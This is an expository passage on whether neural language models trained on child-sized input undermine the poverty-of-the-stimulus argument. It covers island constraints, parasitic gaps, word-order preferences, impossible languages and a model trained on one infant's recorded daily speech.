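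The networks with grammatical trees did best on three broader tests of grammar, but no single bias helped with everything. On POSH-Bench, the networks with trees did better on questions and binding but not on islands. Performance on islands improved when bracket practice was combined with the fading preference for recent words.

The results on questions and binding might somewhat encourage a nativist, because the trees are the closest of the three biases to innate knowledge of phrases. However, the trees came from a program that had learned from sentences analysed by linguists, so the network received correct analyses of English and not just a general expectation that sentences have phrases. Knowing the phrases was also evidently not enough for islands, where nativists have the strongest case for a specifically linguistic constraint. The researchers tried only one version of each bias, at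 one size, so a different version might work better.

### How far children and networks can be compared

Yang and colleagues also collected children's results from older experiments.

| What the experiment tested | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Islands formed by clauses such as "after seeing Jack" | 67% correct at 3 | 78% at 4 |
| Islands formed by relative clauses | 55% at 3 to 4 | 93% at 4 to 5 |
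| Complex yes/no questions | 38% at 3 to 4½ | 80% at 4½ to 6 |
| Binding | 58% at 4 to 4½ | 89% at 6 to 6½ |

The networks improved on binding with more text but reached only about 75% at 100 million words, which is more than almost any child hears by the age of six. This suggests that children make better use of what they hear. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because children had to say a sentence or act out its meaning, while a network only had to give one of two sentences a lower perplexity.

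For questions, the comparison makes the children look worse than they are. The 38% figure counts every kind of mistake in their speech, including doubled auxiliaries. The network's test pairs each correct question with only one alternative, usually the linear error, which none of Crain and Nakayama's children made. Given the same choice, those children would presumably have got nearly all the pairs right.

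Networks and children also learn from different evidence. Networks get clean text, already divided into words, and can go through it many times. Children have to find the words in a stream of sound, but they can often tell what a speaker means. Yang and colleagues point out that seeing the situation isn't essential, since blind children learn language too. But blind children, unlike networks trained on text, still hear who is speaking, touch the things people talk about and take part in conversations.

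Meaning may be especially useful for learning to form questions. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of speech to children and tested them on yes/no questions. The networks became good at predicting this speech, but their questions fitted the linear rule better than the structural one. They were trained on as much language as some children hear, so their failure counts in favour of premise 4, though only for networks of this kind that learn from text alone. In 2024 Yedetore and Najoung Kim reported that networks were more likely to find the structural rule when they also learned what sentences mean. This agrees with Fitz and Chang's earlier result and is open to the same objection, that the modellers decide how to represent the meanings.

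Other researchers have changed the outcome by training for much longer, by having the network predict every word instead of only transforming one sentence into another, or by adding more complex sentences. Yang and colleagues note that most of these successes involve artificial text. The results still show that a single failure can prove little, because two networks with no linguistic bias can generalise according to opposite rules depending on how they were trained.

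### Exceptions to islands

A learner might avoid gaps inside islands because it has rarely met them, so the exceptions are a harder test. "Which letter did you burn without reading?" has a gap after "reading", inside a clause that normally can't contain one. English allows this gap, which linguists call *parasitic*, because there is another gap after "burn". Without that other gap, the sentence is bad: "\*Which letter did you burn the envelope without reading?" Similarly, a question can take the same word out of both halves of a pair joined by "and", as in "What did Mary cook and John eat?", but not out of only one, as in "\*What did Mary cook and John eat soup?"

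Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir argued in 2024 that language models don't master these exceptions, and that this supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) develops the reasoning. Networks stand in for the theory that children have no linguistic biases. If the networks fail, that theory probably predicts that children would fail too, but children succeed. In tests of eight models, all except Meta's large model LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of pairs.

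LLaMA's success suggests that a network can learn the exceptions from enough text. This doesn't help with premise 4, since no child hears that much language, but it makes it less likely that the other models failed because networks can't represent the rule.

One reply is that the test sentences were flawed. According to *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), some contained ambiguous words, some had very complicated phrases around the parasitic gap, and some ungrammatical sentences had several possible repairs. Any of these flaws can change the probabilities a network assigns, whether or not it has the rule. The quality of the sentences had a significant effect on the scores. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on parasitic gaps in English and did well in Norwegian.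 But GPT-4 is a very large model, so again its success does not show what a child could learn.

Some exceptions depend on the particular words. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, although only "saw" has a gap. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) found that language models accept some of these sentences more readily than others, much as people do. By changing the activity inside the models and observing the effect on their predictions, the researchers found that a mechanism that handles ordinary gaps also handled the acceptable exceptions but was blocked in true islands. A general-purpose learner can thus acquire a restriction on gaps like the one linguists describe, which weakens the claim that such a restriction requires an inborn language faculty.

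It remains doubtful whether networks can learn islands from as much language as a child receives. In a 2025 study by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues, networks trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn islands formed by "whether" clauses and by clauses such as "after seeing Jack". Networks trained by Yang and colleagues on similar amounts of text did well above chance on islands, but the test was less strict.

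### Preferences without examples, and impossible languages

Nativists also point to preferences that people show where they have no evidence. English speakers say "these two fluffy dogs", with the adjective nearest the noun, then the numeral, then the demonstrative ("these"). In 2014 Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught people an artificial language in which each noun had only one modifier, so participants saw no evidence of how to order two. When they later had to choose an order for two modifiers, they usually put the adjective closest to the noun.

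Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tried something similar with networks. They took 100 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia and replaced each noun phrase that had several modifiers with phrases that had one each. "These two dogs", for example, would become "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then trained transformers of three sizes and compared the probabilities of 150 phrases in the normal and the reversed order. The smallest networks gave the normal order the higher probability in 76% of cases, the medium ones in 73% and the largest in 70%.

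The networks' pattern differed from the human one. They were most consistent with a demonstrative and a numeral, as in "these two dogs", where networks of the two smaller sizes got 94% right. They were weakest with a demonstrative and an adjective, the combination for which people usually show the strongest preference.

One suggested explanation of the human preference is that learners keep words together if they often occur together. Adjectives tend to go with particular nouns ("fluffy" with "dog", for instance), while a demonstrative like "these" goes with almost any plural noun. In the training text, adjectives had the strongest association with their nouns and demonstratives the weakest. But the strength of these associations did not predict which orders the networks preferred, so the source of the preference is unknown.

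The result shows that a learner without a linguistic bias can prefer an order it has never encountered, but not that the networks have the human preference. In Culbertson and Adger's language the modifiers followed the noun, so people who copied the order of English words would have chosen the wrong answer. The networks learned English, in which the preferred order is also the usual one, and other patterns in English may have guided them. For example, demonstratives never followed the noun in the training text, while numerals and adjectives sometimes did. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld note that this could contribute to the result for "these two dogs" but can't explain the whole pattern.

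A related objection to using networks at all is that they learn too much. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that programs of this kind learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as those that are possible. If so, the programs can't explain why no human language has, for instance, a rule that depends on counting words.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training small transformers on altered versions of English. They scrambled the words in some versions, and in another they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. The networks learned normal English most easily, but only slightly more easily than the version with this counting rule.

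Poor performance on scrambled text is not good evidence of a human-like bias. Word order helps any learner predict the next word, so even an ideal learner would predict less well after a random scramble. The counting rule is a better test because the marker is just as predictable once the learner knows the rule. In 2025 Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir repeated the comparison with more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases the network learned the altered version as easily as the original.

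A network that learned English from as much input as a child gets would refute premise 4 for English, whether or not it could also learn a language whose rules depend on counting words. But if it learned both equally well, something else would have to explain why human languages don't have such rules. That might be an innate bias, or it might be that people find such rules hard to use when they speak.

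### One child's speech, day by day

All of these networks received text in which someone had already identified the words. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings that allow researchers to start before the words have been identified. The team put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days.

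Uri Hasson's group at Princeton used the recordings of eight of these children to train a separate network for each child (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, *The Richness of Experience*, *Science*, November 2026). The study covers sounds and words and leaves grammar for later work.

1. An *encoder* divides the sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels. It has to learn which sounds belong together.
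2. A *decoder* learns to predict the next label from the earlier ones. Its learning starts slowly, so that the labels have time to settle.
3. The network hears each day's speech in its original order. The amount rises from two hours a day in the early months to eight hours from the age of 14 months.
4. At the end of each day, the network replays speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

The researchers count a word as learned once the network has confidently predicted it through at least 90% of its length on 15 occasions. The network does not learn what the word means.

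The network for a girl the researchers call Coral learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 basic sounds of English in about 15 months of simulated time. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist and thousands of words altogether. Parents' reports suggest that Coral herself understood 97 of the listed words at 12 months. The researchers projected from earlier reports that she would understand 632 at 24 months.

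One program transcribed the recordings, and another read the transcripts aloud in clear synthetic voices, which the network received instead of the original speech. This removed background noise, overlapping speech and much of the variation in how people pronounce a word. A program that could already recognise English words had therefore done part of the infant's work. Dupoux's complaint about models that receive tidy words applies here in a milder form, because this network still had to find the words in continuous sound.

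Coral's network struggled to learn words with little or no replay, and it needed 25 to 30 passes a day in total. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a news report on the published study, that the network without replay had not learned a single word by the age of two. At 25 passes, a day with eight hours of speech needs 192 hours of replay. To fit this into twelve hours of sleep, a child would have to replay the speech sixteen times as fast as she had heard it. There is evidence that sleeping brains reactivate recent experiences, but the model does not show that infants do so on anything like this scale.

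Thinner input had an even more striking effect.

| Share of Coral's daily speech | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% (just under an hour) | None |
| 30% (about 2.6 hours) | 80 |
| 70% | About 90% of the number learned from all of it |

Coral's recordings contain about 10 million words a year, or about 830,000 a month, close to Frank's upper bound of a million. A tenth of that is about 83,000 words a month, not far below his figure of 100,000 for children who hear little speech. Those children learn words by the age of two, but the network learned none from a tenth of Coral's input. Raviv and colleagues conclude that models need very dense recordings. The result could also mean that their network needs far more speech than a child does. The network's settings suited Coral's full input, and other settings might have worked better with less speech.

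The networks also matched differences in timing between children, mostly because they had been fitted to each child's vocabulary record. Children knew half of the checklist words at anywhere from about 12 to 22 months, and the networks' timing was off by only 22 days on average. But the researchers had used the same child's record to choose three settings for each network. One setting came from the age at which the child understood 50 words and another from the age at which the child knew half the list. Antipov reports that when the settings were the same, the networks learned at almost the same rate, unlike the children. In this model, then, differences in what children heard explain little of the difference in how fast they learned.

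The most useful result for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that a network that hears enough speech can find sounds and recurring words in it without a built-in list of either. Nativists who base their case on question formation or syntactic islands can accept this, because they never claimed that children are born with the words of English.

### Ideal learners, process models or neither

One reason not to treat networks as ideal learners is that they benefit from replay. Hearing the same recording again adds no evidence, so an ideal learner would gain nothing from it, but Coral's network could hardly learn without replay. A network's results also depend partly on chance, while an ideal learner's would not. Yang and colleagues trained each transformer three times with different random starting values, and at 30 million words the scores on "wanna" had a standard deviation of 14 percentage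 points.

The networks also leave evidence unused. If sentences average eight words, 10 million words contain 1.25 million sentences. At a rate of 0.22%, about 2,750 of these are decisive questions. An ideal learner that gained one bit from each would have overwhelming evidence against Freidin's permissive grammar, which lets speakers move any auxiliary. Yet the transformer did no better on questions when its training text included these sentences than when it didn't. A network's failure therefore doesn't show that the text lacked the necessary information.

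Most networks are not process models of children either. They are trained by going through the same text repeatedly and calculating, for millions of weights at once, how each contributed to an error. Few researchers propose that a child does this. In *On the goals of linguistic theory*, Portelance and Jasbi (2024) use Chomsky's three standards for theories of grammar to describe what such a model would lack. A model is *observationally adequate* if it produces the right sentences, and *descriptively adequate* if it also gives them the right structure. For example, "Pancakes or bacon and eggs" has two meanings because the words can be grouped in two ways. A model is *explanatorily adequate* if it also accounts for how a learner arrives at the grammar.

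POSH-Bench mainly tests whether a network separates good sentences from bad ones, which is the first of these standards. Portelance and Jasbi argue that a network could in principle meet the others, because it can form internal categories that go beyond the words. They have more confidence in networks that explicitly infer a grammar, because researchers can inspect the structures those networks assign. They also suggest comparing an untrained network and its training procedure to a theory of what the child brings to learning, and the trained network to the grammar of one language. On this view, a network's design amounts to a hypothesis about innate biases, even though its designers may not know what those biases are.

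The First 1,000 Days network comes closest to a process model. It receives speech in order, and its testable implication is that children need replay to learn words. But if we treat it as a description of the child, its failures also become predictions about children, including that a toddler who hears an hour of speech a day will learn no words. The POSH-Bench networks are more simply described as particular learners than as ideal learners or process models. They might provide a counterexample to premise 4, and how they learn doesn't matter for that purpose.

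In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths linked rational and process models more deliberately. They transferred a Bayesian prior over formal languages, similar to that of Yuan Yang and Piantadosi's learner, to a neural network.

1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Let a copy of the network learn from a few of its strings, and measure how well it predicts others.
3. Adjust the network's *starting* weights so that a copy would have learned this language better.
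4. Repeat with many more languages.

The network ended up with starting weights that let it quickly learn whatever the prior makes probable. It could learn formal languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian learner does, but without a long search through possible programs. Because it was still an ordinary network, McCoy and Griffiths could also train it on English sentences, and it did slightly better than a network with random starting weights.

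This method addresses part of the complaint that rational models neglect the steps of learning. Researchers can state the bias precisely as a prior, and the network can apply it in a reasonable time. The method also separates a learner's bias from how the learner represents it, since a network can behave as if it preferred short programs without containing any. However, the improvement on English was small, so a preference for the kinds of pattern found in formal languages does not by itself explain how children learn so much from so little data. The method also does not show whether such a bias is innate, because either evolution or earlier experience could have set a child's starting weights.
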